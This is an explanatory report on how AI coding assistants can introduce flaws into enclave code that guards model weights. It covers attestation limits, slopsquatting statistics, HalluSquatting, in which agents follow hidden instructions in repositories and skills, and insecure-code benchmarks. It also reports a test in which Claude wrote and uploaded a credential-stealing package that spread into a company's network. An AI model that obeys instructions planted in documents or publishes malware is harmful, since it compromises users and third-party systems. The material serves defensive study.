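# AI coding assistants as a way to subvert security-critical code

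## What an enclave proves about its code, and where coding assistants enter

AI coding assistants use language models to complete, write, edit or review software. Developers use them for ordinary applications and for security-critical code, meaning code that other protections depend on, such as an encryption library, an operating system kernel or the program that decides who may log in. A flaw introduced into such code through an assistant, whether accidentally or deliberately, can defeat protections that are themselves sound.

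Code inside a hardware enclave is a demanding test case. An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is an isolated area of a computer, sometimes a whole virtual machine, whose memory the operator of the host computer cannot read. Messaging services and hospitals can use enclaves to process private data on rented machines. AI companies can also use them to guard model weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with a copy could use to run the model. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (since renamed Irregular), sets out a design for this. The chip maker NVIDIA publishes a related design, in which a model's owner keeps control of the weights on a customer's premises. *Confidential Inference Systems* adds that owners of the most dangerous models may want to keep the weights out of the direct reach of even their own staff.

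### How an enclave keeps the operator out

On an ordinary cloud server, a program called the hypervisor runs the customers' virtual machines and can read everything in their memory, as can anyone with enough privileges over it. Cloud providers rely on background checks and access audits, but these don't remove the technical ability to read that memory. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes a hardware alternative from the chip maker AMD. The processor encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never holds, and hardware checks detect attempts to swap, replay or remap the encrypted contents. The operator can still switch the machine off, and some information may leak through timing and shared parts of the chip. The design is also not claimed to withstand physical attacks on the running machine.

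Intel sells two versions of the idea, SGX for a single program and TDX for a whole virtual machine. Valamehr (2026) writes in *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* that TDX is meant to protect workloads even against malicious insiders, people who can use their authorised access to an organisation's systems to do harm.

Security engineers describe the gain in terms of the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. In a conventional deployment, this base includes the provider's entire software stack. For an enclave, *They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) reduces it to the processor, the enclave firmware and the code inside. The isolation is also worthless if the program at the far end that checks the enclave's credentials accepts anything, and *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and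 colleagues, 2026) adds that program to the base.

Even when an enclave reduces the amount of code that must be trusted, the remainder can be large. An SGX enclave can hold one short program, but a confidential virtual machine usually includes a Linux kernel. The firmware is growing too. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) reports that version 1.5 of Intel's TDX module has 34,862 more lines than version 1.0. The protection depends on what each line's author wrote.

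### Measurement, attestation and the release of a key

A remote party cannot tell from isolation alone which program is in the enclave, so the hardware computes a measurement, a cryptographic hash of the code and settings it loads. A hash function turns data of any length into a short number of fixed length. Changing one bit of the data gives an unrelated number, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that produce the same number.

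AMD's chips build the measurement up one page of memory at a time, as Asad and colleagues explain. Leaving out some bookkeeping, each step computes

new digest = SHA-384(old digest, SHA-384(page contents), address, page type, permissions)

where SHA-384 is a standard hash function. Every step folds in the result of the last one, so the final value depends on the order and position of the pages as well as on what they contain. In a typical launch it covers the virtual machine's firmware, the Linux kernel, the small file system the kernel starts from, the kernel's command line and the initial state of the processor. Anything that the machine loads later falls outside it, including files on a mounted disk and code from the network. The usual repair is a chain: measured code carries the hash of the next piece and refuses to load anything that does not match.

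In remote attestation, the hardware signs a statement of the measurement, and a distant party checks it before releasing any secrets. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, is the Internet Engineering Task Force's architecture for this procedure. It calls the enclave's side the attester. A verifier compares the attester's evidence with reference values, and a relying party acts on the result. In one use case, a manufacturer's server releases a machine-learning model, or the key to decrypt it, once a device has passed the check.

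Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how an enclave gets the key to encrypted model weights. The weights are stored encrypted, and a key server holds the key. The enclave opens a secure channel to the server and sends an attestation document, signed by the hardware, that contains the enclave's measurement and a single-use public key. The server verifies the document, encrypts the weights' key with that public key and sends it back. Only the enclave has the matching private key, so the messages are of no use to the host that carries them.

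The rule that governs the release can be very short. In an example from *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves*, AWS's documentation for its version of the technology, one line of the key's policy contains the approved hash. The service permits decryption only if the hash in the signed attestation document matches the approved one, and it denies any request without a valid document.

### The limit of attestation

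According to Asad and colleagues, the signature shows only that genuine AMD hardware produced the report, which firmware versions that hardware has, and that the virtual machine started from a particular set of bytes. It does not show that the code is correct or secure, or that nobody has broken into the machine since launch. For a closed-source program, it does not even show that the binary does what the vendor advertises. They write that "the measurement is an identity, not a behavioural assertion." If someone has built a backdoor into the image, the hardware hashes the backdoor with everything else and signs the result.

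Attestation can also fail to identify code correctly. According to Asad and colleagues, researchers have extracted the root signing secret from first-generation SEV-SNP chips, which is enough to forge attestation reports from the affected chips. Manufacturers can try to repair this defect, but even on perfect hardware, attestation would not show how the code behaves.

Wilde and colleagues describe the aim of enclaves as shifting trust from developers to code, because users can read the code instead of relying on the developer's integrity. This is right as long as someone competent reads the code and can confirm that it matches the running program. Often they can't. The researchers failed to reproduce the measurement from source in 91% of the 115 deployments they examined. Where nobody outside can check, users have to trust the people who write, build and approve the enclave's code instead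 of the machine's administrators. An administrator who could once copy the weights out of memory now sees only ciphertext, but a developer who gets a bad change merged into the enclave program can reach the weights.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's list of risks supports this. It includes a compromised build environment, compromised developer workstations, third-party packages in the image, and loose rules about who may edit the key server's policy. None of these involves attacking the enclave hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also cite a 2024 RAND report on securing model weights. Its top two security levels require the code inside the enclave to be prespecified, audited and signed, but only the audit examines what the code does.

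*Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) proposes attesting the audit itself. Automated checks run inside an enclave, and the hardware signs their verdicts together with a hash of the source code. A second certificate ties the same source to the finished program. A remote party could then learn, without seeing the source, that the running program came from code that passed a check such as a static analyser or an AI code audit. Imamura's working prototype uses Bandit, a security analyser for Python. The scheme narrows the gap, but it certifies only a tool's verdict, so code with a flaw the tool misses can still be certified.

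### The kinds of coding assistant

A completion tool proposes the next few lines while a developer types, and the developer accepts or ignores them. A chat assistant takes a request in ordinary language and returns code that the developer copies into the project. A coding agent also runs commands, installs packages and submits changes by itself. An AI reviewer reads someone else's proposed change and comments on it or, if the project allows it, approves it.

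GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes an agent that can research a repository, make a plan, change code on a separate branch and open a pull request, which is a formal proposal to merge the change. The agent runs on GitHub's infrastructure, while a separate "agent mode" edits files on the developer's own machine. GitHub also offers Copilot as a reviewer of pull requests, so Copilot can both write and review the same change.

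An enclave team that bans coding assistants may still have their output in its measurement. Confidential virtual machines commonly measure a Linux kernel, and the project accepts AI-assisted patches under the rules in the Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants*. An AI agent may not add the "Signed-off-by" line that certifies a contribution, and the human who submits the patch must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. The rules shipped with Linux 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*, and also ask for an "Assisted-by" tag on patches that had AI help. The tag depends on the submitter's honesty, and neither it nor the kernel's measurement shows how well the patch was reviewed.

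### From a prompt to an approved measurement

An imaginary company serves its model from enclaves. The enclave program is a loader that fetches the encrypted weights, obtains the key, decrypts the weights and starts the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a well-designed loader works for many models and may seldom need changes. But the company has adopted a new compressed file format for its weights, so the loader needs a function to read it.

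1. A developer describes the function to an assistant, and the assistant writes it. This is the plainest point of entry, and a sensitive one. The file arrives through the host, which the threat model treats as the attacker's territory, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a parsing bug in an enclave program could let an attacker run code inside the enclave or carry secrets out of its memory.

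2. The new function has to decompress data, so the assistant's code names a package that does this. The package is a dependency, code by other people that the build tools will download from a package registry, a public store such as PyPI or npm. Here the assistant's output is only a name. That name decides whose code will run in the same enclave as the decrypted weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise cutting third-party content to a minimum and auditing the remainder.

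3. Someone adds the package to the build file. A coding agent makes the edit itself, while a developer with a chat assistant pastes in the suggested lines. They can settle which version of the package the build uses, where it comes from and what else it brings along.

4. A reviewer approves the change. If the reviewer is a person, the assistant contributes at most a summary of the change for that person to read. If it is an AI reviewer, the assistant's output is the approval itself. This is the one step in the sequence at which anybody is supposed to ask what the code does.

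5. The build pipeline, the automated steps that turn source code and dependencies into a finished program, produces the enclave image. For Amazon's enclaves the build tool prints the measurements as it makes the image, as the documentation of the software vendor Anjuna describes. An assistant's output is present at this step if an assistant wrote the pipeline's scripts, or if an agent has permission to run commands there.

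6. Someone adds the new hash to the key server's policy. Where a company keeps its policies in files alongside its code, an agent can propose this edit like any other. The person who approves it sees a string of hexadecimal digits, from which nobody can read off anything about the program.

After the sixth step, the key server gives the weights' key to the new image on request and withholds it from any image that differs by even one bit. If the parser contains a hole, or the package contains something worse, attestation still works as designed, but the exact image it verifies is the one with the flaw.

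Changing the policy can change who makes the final decision, but someone still has to make it. Some systems let the verifier approve a signing key instead of a particular hash, so the policy doesn't need editing for every release. The decision then belongs to whoever can get an image signed. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe attacks that exploit old policy entries by loading a retired enclave that has a known flaw but still has access to the key. And if the key server is an ordinary cloud service, an attacker who takes over the administrator's account can rewrite the policy and decrypt the weights without using an enclave. RAND's top two levels avoid this by keeping the key inside an enclave, but someone has to write that enclave's program too.

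People made mistakes and chose bad packages at each of these steps long before AI did any of the work. Now an assistant contributes too, and its output depends on training data and weights that the company may never have inspected. Bad code can reach the enclave through the assistant by four routes, which differ mainly in who has to act beforehand.

A model may name a package that does not exist, which is called package hallucination. In slopsquatting, an attacker registers the invented name, so the build downloads the attacker's code. A model may also write insecure code without an attacker's involvement. In data poisoning, someone plants material in the training data to change what the model does. A backdoored model behaves normally until a particular input, the trigger, appears, and then inserts a deliberate flaw, called a planted vulnerability. Poisoning is one way to make a backdoored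 model, so the two overlap; the table separates them by how much of the training the attacker has to control.

| Route | Who acts | What they must control | Does anyone intend harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented packages | An outsider who registers a name that models invent | An account on a public package registry | Yes, the person who registers the name |
| Honest mistakes | Only the developer and the assistant, at their normal work | Nothing | No, though an attacker may find the flaw later |
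| Poisoned training data | Someone who places material where a model's trainers will collect it | A part of the training data | Yes, the poisoner |
| Backdoored models | Someone who trains, alters or distributes the model | The training process or the model's weights | Yes, whoever installs the backdoor |

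## Package names that models invent and attackers register

The loader in the example needed a package to decompress its weights, and the assistant supplied a name. A language model generates package names the same way it generates other text, by predicting what is likely to come next, so it sometimes produces a plausible name for a package that does not exist. Such a package hallucination does little harm on its own, because the build tool finds nothing under that name in the registry and the installation fails with an error.

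An invented package name becomes dangerous when an attacker publishes malicious code under it, which is called slopsquatting. The attacker can do this without contacting the victim or the AI company. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), Churilov notes that anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI, the main Python registry, or npm, its JavaScript counterpart, and that neither reviews first-time uploads.

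Two older attacks also trick build tools into fetching the wrong package. In typosquatting, the attacker registers a name a letter or two away from that of a popular package and waits for someone to mistype the popular name. Dependency confusion exploits internal packages, which companies often keep only on their own servers. If an outsider publishes a package with the same name on a public registry, the build tool may fetch the public one. In slopsquatting, the developer copies the name exactly as the model wrote it, so proofreading doesn't help, and the attacker doesn't need a leaked private name.

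The word "slopsquatting" dates from April 2025. According to a note in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026), Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined it ("slop" is slang for careless AI output) and Andrew Nesbitt spread it on the social network Mastodon. The security company Socket used it in a blog post on 8 April. For about a year before that, researchers had been measuring models' tendency to invent package names.

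### The 2024 baseline

An early experiment by Bar Lanyado suggested that people would install such packages. Lanyado asked several models 2,500 coding questions and published a harmless package under an invented name that kept recurring in their answers. *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, on Simon Willison's Weblog, reports that the package had 30,000 downloads in three months. That figure doesn't show how many people installed it, since automated scanners download packages too, but it is high for a package with no publicity beyond the models' answers.

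The first systematic measurement of invented package names was *We Have a Package for You!* by Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), published at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. The researchers gave Python and JavaScript coding questions to 16 models and collected 576,000 code samples. About half of the questions came from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and a language model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages.

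Only 7% of the output contained an explicit install command, so the researchers also showed each code sample to the model that had written it and asked which packages the code required. They then asked the model which packages the original task would need. They compared every name with the packages on PyPI and npm in January 2024. A name that a squatter had already registered would have passed as real, so the results are a lower bound.

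The models produced 2.23 million package references, of which 440,445 (19.7%) were to packages that did not exist. These included 205,474 different invented names. The commercial models, all from OpenAI's GPT series, invented an average of 5.2% of the packages they referenced, compared with 21.7% for the open-source models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%.

Secondary accounts often misstate the unit of the 19.7%, which is a share of package references. A single code sample can contain several references. On one page, the security company Endor Labs writes that 19.7% of samples contained an invented name, but correctly gives the figure as a share of references in a table. The difference can be large. If every sample had four references and each had an independent 19.7% chance of being invented, 58% of samples would contain at least one invented name. Real errors cluster, so the true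 share of samples is probably lower than that, but it can't be calculated from the 19.7% alone.

To test whether the invented names were random, Spracklen and colleagues also took 500 prompts that had produced one and ran each prompt ten more times. In 43% of cases the same name came back every time, and in 39% it never came back. Attackers have more reason to register a name that reappears on every request, since they have little use for one that appears only once.

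Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the output is, somewhat reduced the rate of invented names. Preventing the models from choosing unlikely words raised it slightly on average. This suggests that an invented name is often the model's most probable answer, which fits the finding that so many names repeat. In a further test, three of four models could tell real names from invented ones with more than 75% accuracy when asked directly, so they had some of the relevant information but didn't use it while writing code.

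### The 2026 replication

Churilov asked five newer models the same questions in late April 2026 and collected one answer per question from each, 199,840 in total. The paper's fourth version, from November 2026, replaces all earlier figures.

| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Python only | JavaScript only | Answers with at least one invented name | No usable code returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
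| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

The ranking again depends on the unit. GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of invented names per package mention but the lowest per answer. Its per-answer rate is low mainly because it returned no usable code for nearly a third of the questions, and an answer without code can't name a package.

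All five rates fall between GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59% and the 5.2% average for commercial models in 2024. DeepSeek V3.2, the only model in the group with publicly downloadable weights, no longer has a clearly different rate from the commercial models. The models now invent more package names for Python than for JavaScript, the reverse of what the 2024 study found. Churilov suggests that this may be because package naming is less regular in Python, but did not test it.

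The percentages are similar to those from 2024, but the comparison is rough. Spracklen and colleagues got most of their names by asking the models for lists of packages, while Churilov extracted names from install commands and import statements in the models' answers. The questions have also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would make their rates look better than they are. On the other hand, none of the models could look anything up.

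Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave rates of 4.62–6.10% and reported 127 names that all five models invented. Churilov withdrew these figures for three reasons. The earlier check used package lists from 2025, so it counted real packages published after the lists were made as invented. It also counted many import names as invented packages because they differed from the names of the real packages. For instance, Python code correctly imports the image library Pillow as "PIL". Finally, some of the numbers could not be reproduced from the stored data. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the corrections cut the count of invented mentions from 1,394 to 1,098, and 189 of the 296 mentions removed were import names of real packages.

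The new version queries each live registry with two methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. It also checks whether the package existed when the model named it. This matters for slopsquatting because a name that was unregistered in April and registered in November would otherwise look like a correct answer.

After the corrections, all five models invented the same 104 names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. An attacker who registers one of these names could reach users of four AI companies. Churilov suggests that the models' training data contains the same mistakes, such as tutorials that call a package by an informal name. If so, no single company can remove the problem by retraining its own model. More than half of the shared names (54) are one character away from a real package, so slopsquatting overlaps with typosquatting.

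### How many invented names lead anywhere

An invented name is dangerous only if someone registers it, and the 2024 study did not measure how often that happens. In Churilov's data, which cover about six months, 25 of the 2,282 names that did not exist when a model produced them (about 1%) had appeared on a registry by 7 November 2026.

Only one of these packages is known to have carried malware, and npm has removed it. Two are empty, and the other 22 contain files that Churilov did not inspect. Researchers and defenders also register names to keep them away from attackers, so the 1% registration rate is weak evidence of malicious intent.

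An accidental release gave some evidence on whether publishing such names helps attackers. Churilov's list of shared names went into a public repository on 30 April and stayed there until November. During that time, outsiders registered one of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, about 1% of each group. The comparison is weak because, with groups of this size, it could reliably detect only an increase from 1% to at least about 10.5%.

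At least 23 of the names that the models suggested had once hosted malware that the registries later removed. Thirteen are on npm, which now holds them with its own placeholder packages. When Socket reviewed Churilov's earlier list, it judged that attackers could not register a name held this way. The other ten were on PyPI, which removed the packages without replacing them. The models may have learned some of these names from text written while the packages were live.

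Suppose a company's assistants mention packages 10,000 times and invent the name 3.63% of the time, the rate for Claude Haiku 4.5, the best of the five models. That makes 363 invented mentions. If 1% of invented names are registered, and the mentions are spread evenly over the names, then very roughly four of the 363 lead to a package that exists, which may or may not be malicious.

The weak point of this estimate is its assumption of an even spread. Churilov's five models produced 6,363 mentions of invented names, and the 104 shared names accounted for 2,699 of them, or 42%. Each shared name came up 26 times on average, while the others averaged fewer than two mentions each. If attackers registered names at random, the expected number would still be four, but that average would be misleading because most companies would encounter no registered name and a few would encounter the same one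 repeatedly. The repeat test from 2024 also suggests this clustering, since a developer who asks a similar question a week later will often get the same invented name.

The average goes up if attackers choose the frequent names. If the 363 mentions follow the pattern of the pooled data, about 154 of them fall on the shared names, and an attacker who held all of those names would catch all 154. Nobody could register every one. Four of the npm names begin with a prefix that belongs to an organisation, so outsiders cannot publish under them, and PyPI's rules left only 41 of the Python names on the earlier, longer list open to registration. The estimate of four assumes that nobody deliberately chooses the frequent names, so a determined attacker would realistically catch somewhere between four and 154 mentions.

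Churilov tested models released between October 2025 and March 2026, so these rates don't cover the newer models released since. They also leave out the smaller and older models that many people still use, which Churilov thinks may invent names as often as the models of 2024 did.

*Names Can Hurt* (2026) describes an agent for coding models that people run on their own machines. The agent checks the package names in each answer and, if one looks invented, prompts the model again at a higher temperature before passing the task to a different model. It raises the temperature because repeating the request at the same setting would often produce the same invented name, even though higher temperatures make invention more likely in general.

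### When agents do the installing

A developer who copies a suggested install command has a chance to question the package name, but an agent with permission to run commands can install the package without that check. The agent can also follow instructions it finds on a web page, so attackers can reach it through web pages as well as package registries.

Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, call their version of the attack HalluSquatting. They tested GitHub repositories and "skills" (bundles of instructions and scripts that an agent can install to do a new kind of task), but not package registries. A GitHub address combines the owner's name with the project's name, but users often give only the project's name and leave the model to supply the owner.

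For ten 2025 projects that were trending on GitHub at the time of the study, the six models got the owner wrong in 92.4% of queries. For five projects from 2013 to 2018, the rate was 0.9%, probably because the old projects were in the training data and most of the new ones were not. In 27% of the queries about new projects, the invented owner was an account name that anybody could have registered. The rates for new projects are not comparable with Churilov's 4%, because a question about a project newer than the model's training is close to the worst case. The higher error rate for new projects does agree with the 2024 study, in which models invented more package names when asked about recent topics.

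In tests with the coding agent Cursor CLI, 93.4% of the addresses were right when the agent searched the web first, and 99.1% were wrong when it didn't. The agent skipped the search about a third of the time, and whether it did depended on the model and even on how the user phrased the request. Claude Opus 4.5 searched in most of its runs with this agent and never produced a wrong address. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually didn't search and was wrong in 71.5% of runs on average. To estimate its exposure, a company therefore needs to know what its agent does before fetching something, as well as the model's hallucination rate.

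Spira and colleagues then demonstrated the full attack by registering an address that the models kept inventing for one popular project. Six coding assistants fetched the repository and followed its hidden instructions in 20% to 65% of trials. With skills, the rates were 40% to 100%. The researchers report that the copies they put online were harmless and that the malicious versions ran only on their own machines.

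Another experiment reached the networks of real companies. Some websites publish a file called llms.txt, a proposed convention for giving AI systems a guide to a site, according to Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026). Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) reports that researchers at an Israeli startup scanned 6,214 web domains belonging to defence contractors, large technology companies and other members of the Fortune 500, and found 120 sites whose llms.txt files pointed to packages or web domains that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a handful of the names and published packages that only contacted their server.

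TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that the first contact came within an hour, from a Fortune 500 company, and that a few dozen more companies followed. The agents that installed the packages included Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Models may have invented some of these names, but a renamed package or a copying mistake also leaves documentation pointing to a name that anyone can register, and an agent that treats documentation as instructions will install the package either way. The number of companies is worrying because the experiment was short and the researchers had claimed only some of the available names.

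Agents can also spread an invented name among themselves. The security company Aikido describes a package name that a model had apparently made up and that spread from one agent skill to another as people copied the skills without reading them closely. A researcher registered the name before any attacker did, and nobody was harmed. Once an invented name is in a document, correcting the model that produced it no longer helps, because later agents read the name there and install the package.

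Criminals have done the same, but the clearest cases involve web addresses instead of packages. SC Media's *Attackers exploit AI-hallucinated web domains through ‘phantom squatting’* (2026) reports that Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research group, observed two cases in which attackers had registered domains that models invent. One domain resembled a national postal service's and the other a bank's. Different models often invented the same domains, much as they do with packages.

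The attackers behind a campaign known as PromptMink wrote packages designed to get models to recommend them, rather than depending on invented names. Amazon warned about this practice in August 2026. Checking whether a model made up the name would not stop it, because the recommended package is the one the attacker meant the developer to find.

Sophos describes a test in which Claude found a document that told developers to install a Python package that did not exist on PyPI. Claude wrote a malicious package with that name, set up an email address and an account, and uploaded the package to the public registry. It was online for about an hour and reached 15 legitimate systems. One was a security company's scanner that routinely installs new PyPI packages to analyse them. The code stole credentials from the scanner and used them to move further into the company's network. This was not strictly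 slopsquatting, because the name came from a document, but it shows that within about an hour an unknown package can reach machines that will run it.

The public evidence of harm from slopsquatting in the narrow sense is thin. Models invent package names at a steady rate, and experiments show that people and agents install packages registered under previously unclaimed names. But Churilov found only one confirmed piece of malware among 2,282 invented names, and no known victim. Some attacks may have gone unnoticed, because a victim who finds malware in a package has no particular reason to ask which model suggested it.

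### What this means for enclave code

An enclave program should have few dependencies, which keeps this risk small. If a team adds ten packages to its loader over several years, all on an assistant's suggestion, then at Churilov's lowest rate the expected number of invented names is 0.36. With 1% of them registered, the chance that one leads to an existing package is about one in 275, and that package may not be malicious. The attacker also can't easily choose who installs the package, so slopsquatting is a poor way to target a particular company's model weights.

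The two main studies cover Python and JavaScript, but teams often write enclave code in C, C++ or Rust. Spracklen and colleagues left out C and C++ because those languages don't rely on a central public registry, which the attack needs. Rust has one, and *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) studies models inventing package names in Rust, where packages are called crates.

Ordinary build controls reduce the risk further. Version pinning specifies one exact version of a package instead of the latest, so the build keeps using the old version if an attacker later takes over the package and publishes a bad update. A lock file also fixes the versions of everything those packages depend on, and it usually records a cryptographic hash of each file, so the build tool rejects a file that someone has swapped. An approved mirror is a company's own server with copies of the packages it has accepted.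 If the build machines can reach only the mirror, an invented name produces an error even when an attacker has registered it on the public registry. A hermetic build, which has no network access, enforces the same limit more strictly.

Pinning, lock files and attestation don't protect against a package that is already malicious when it is first added. Suppose the assistant suggests a decompression package that does not belong to any real project, and an attacker has registered that name. The developer or agent adds it to the build file. The build tool then fetches the attacker's package, computes its hash and writes the hash into the lock file. From then on, the lock file guarantees that every build contains exactly this package.

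A mirror helps at this point only if someone has to approve each new package. Some companies run mirrors that fetch any package from the public registry on request and keep a copy, which speeds up builds and protects against outages but lets every package through without review. On a stricter mirror, slopsquatting works only if the reviewer mistakes the attacker's package for a legitimate one.

Checking that a package exists gives almost no protection, because a nonexistent package would fail to install anyway and the dangerous names are the ones an attacker has already registered. Measured hallucination rates are also little help in judging a particular package. A better check is to find the documentation of the project the developer actually wants to use and compare the package name there with the one the assistant gave. The package's age is also useful evidence, since squatted packages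 will often be young. In Churilov's data, the invented names that someone went on to register were first taken a median of about three months after the measurement began. A waiting period for new packages would catch some of these, although a patient attacker can wait longer.

The loader example is one of the riskier cases. The company has just adopted a new file format, so the package that reads it may be newer than the assistant's training data, and models invent package names most often when the subject is new. A new package would not look suspicious to the reviewer either, because the format is also new.

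Review can also come too late, because installing a package from PyPI or npm can run its code immediately, before any program imports it. If an agent tries out three decompression packages on a developer's workstation and proposes the best one, the reviewer sees one name, but all three have already had a chance to run. Malware on that workstation can then alter source code that the developer later submits under their own name. The mirror therefore has to cover developers' machines and the places where agents run, as well as the final build.

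## Insecure code that assistants write without any attacker

Unlike an invented package name, which does no harm until somebody registers it, an insecure function is a vulnerability as soon as it is in the code. When the developer in the loader example asks for code to read the new weight format, the assistant can return a function that reads every valid file correctly but lets a malformed one overwrite the enclave's memory. This can happen even if nobody intends it and the model's code doesn't get worse on particular inputs.

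A model can produce insecure code without causing the developers who use it to ship less secure code. Sandoval (2026) points out in *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?* that people edit and reject what a model suggests, so many of its bugs never reach the finished program. People also write bugs of their own. If a model's code were flawed 40% of the time and a developer's unaided code 45% of the time, the model would be unsafe, but the developer would still be slightly better off using it. To measure the effect in practice, researchers need to study real developers and include a control group that works without the assistant.

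### The early studies

Concern about insecure code from assistants began with *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, which circulated in 2021 and appeared at a security conference in 2022. Pearce and colleagues gave GitHub Copilot tasks in which a careless answer would contain a known kind of vulnerability, and they tested its output without involving developers. About 40% of the code was vulnerable.

Asare and colleagues later recreated situations in which programmers had introduced known vulnerabilities and had Copilot complete the code. Copilot repeated the human mistake in about a third of cases, according to *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026), which reviews this early work. The researchers picked only cases in which programmers had made the mistake, so this figure doesn't show that Copilot makes fewer such mistakes than programmers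 do.

Two user studies of people coding with an assistant reached different results. Perry and colleagues at Stanford gave 47 students and professionals five security tasks in Python, JavaScript and C. Those who had the assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those who didn't, and were more likely to overestimate its security. In "Lost at C" (2023), Sandoval and colleagues had 58 students write a shopping list in C, half of them with an assistant. The assisted half introduced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than the unassisted half. Sandoval describes the assistant's effect on this task as basically neutral.

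Both studies used OpenAI's Codex, so the model can't explain the disagreement. The tasks probably explain much of it. Perry's participants were solving security problems, so those who handed the task to the assistant also handed over the security decision. Sandoval's participants wrote an ordinary program, a shopping list, in C, where memory errors are easy to make. Sandoval notes that bugs are so common in C, with or without help, that they can hide a difference between the groups, and that the result could be reversed for a web backend. A limit of 10% also doesn't rule out a smaller real effect. In a third user study, with 25 participants and two C tasks, Asare and colleagues found that Copilot improved security only on the more complex problem.

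### Current models on tests of function and security

Newer benchmarks check both whether code works and whether it is secure, because a program that does nothing has no vulnerabilities. In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built one called SusVibes from 186 features of open-source Python projects. For each feature, they found a past change that fixed a vulnerability, went back to the version before the fix, deleted the feature and asked a coding agent to write it again. The agent works in the whole repository, which averages 236,000 lines, and can run its code. The request describes the feature but doesn't mention the vulnerability. One set of tests then checks whether the feature works, and another checks whether the old vulnerability has come back.

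The agent that produced the most working code in that study used Claude Sonnet 4. Its solutions worked in 57% of tasks and were also secure in 11.8%, so about four in five working solutions were insecure.

SusVibes measures how often an agent avoids a security mistake that a person once made. Zhao and colleagues chose only tasks where the human developers' original code fails the security tests, so the agents' results on the 186 tasks don't show that agents did worse than people. The benchmark also can't detect new mistakes that agents make where people made none.

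Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* extends SusVibes to 200 tasks, and the company has kept testing new models on it. The table combines scores from the benchmark's page with the September results in Compagna (2026), *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*. The last column is calculated from the other two and matters most to a team that merges any code that passes its functional tests.

| Agent and model | Works | Works and is secure | Share of working solutions that fail the security tests |
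|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.3% | 7.8% | 86% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 72% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 70% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 56% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 58% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 36.9% | 58% |

The best secure score rose quickly, from 24.0% at the end of May 2026 to about 37% in early September. But more than half of the best agents' working solutions still had the old vulnerability, even though Endor Labs instructs the agents to follow security best practice. These scores don't cover models released since September.

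The fixes for these vulnerabilities are public, so a model may remember one instead of working it out. Endor Labs counts a solution as a failure when it finds evidence of this. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reports that the adjustment cut Claude Opus 5's secure score from 46.4% to 32.4% and Claude Fable 5.1's from 41.3% to 37.4% (36.9% in the later post). A model that remembered a fix might have worked it out anyway, so the adjusted scores are probably a little low and the unadjusted ones too high. Endor Labs sells a security product for coding agents and has an interest in low scores, but the gap had already appeared in the academic study.

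BaxBench, another benchmark, has models write whole web backends and then runs attacks against them. Von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025) report in *AUTOBAXBUILDER* that the best model they tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote working code for 81% of BaxBench's tasks and code that was also secure for 60%. They then had a language model generate 40 new scenarios, with tests and attacks. On these, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 83% for working code but 36% for code that was also secure.

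Stricter testing explains part of the drop. Von Arx and colleagues ran newly generated attacks on BaxBench's own scenarios, and these attacks marked more than twice as many solutions insecure as the experts' hand-written ones had. They audited all 71 new attacks and found only one unsound, so the original 60% was too high. Harder tasks can't explain the whole drop, because the model scored only 36% even on the simplest new scenarios, which have fewer functions to implement than the average BaxBench scenario.

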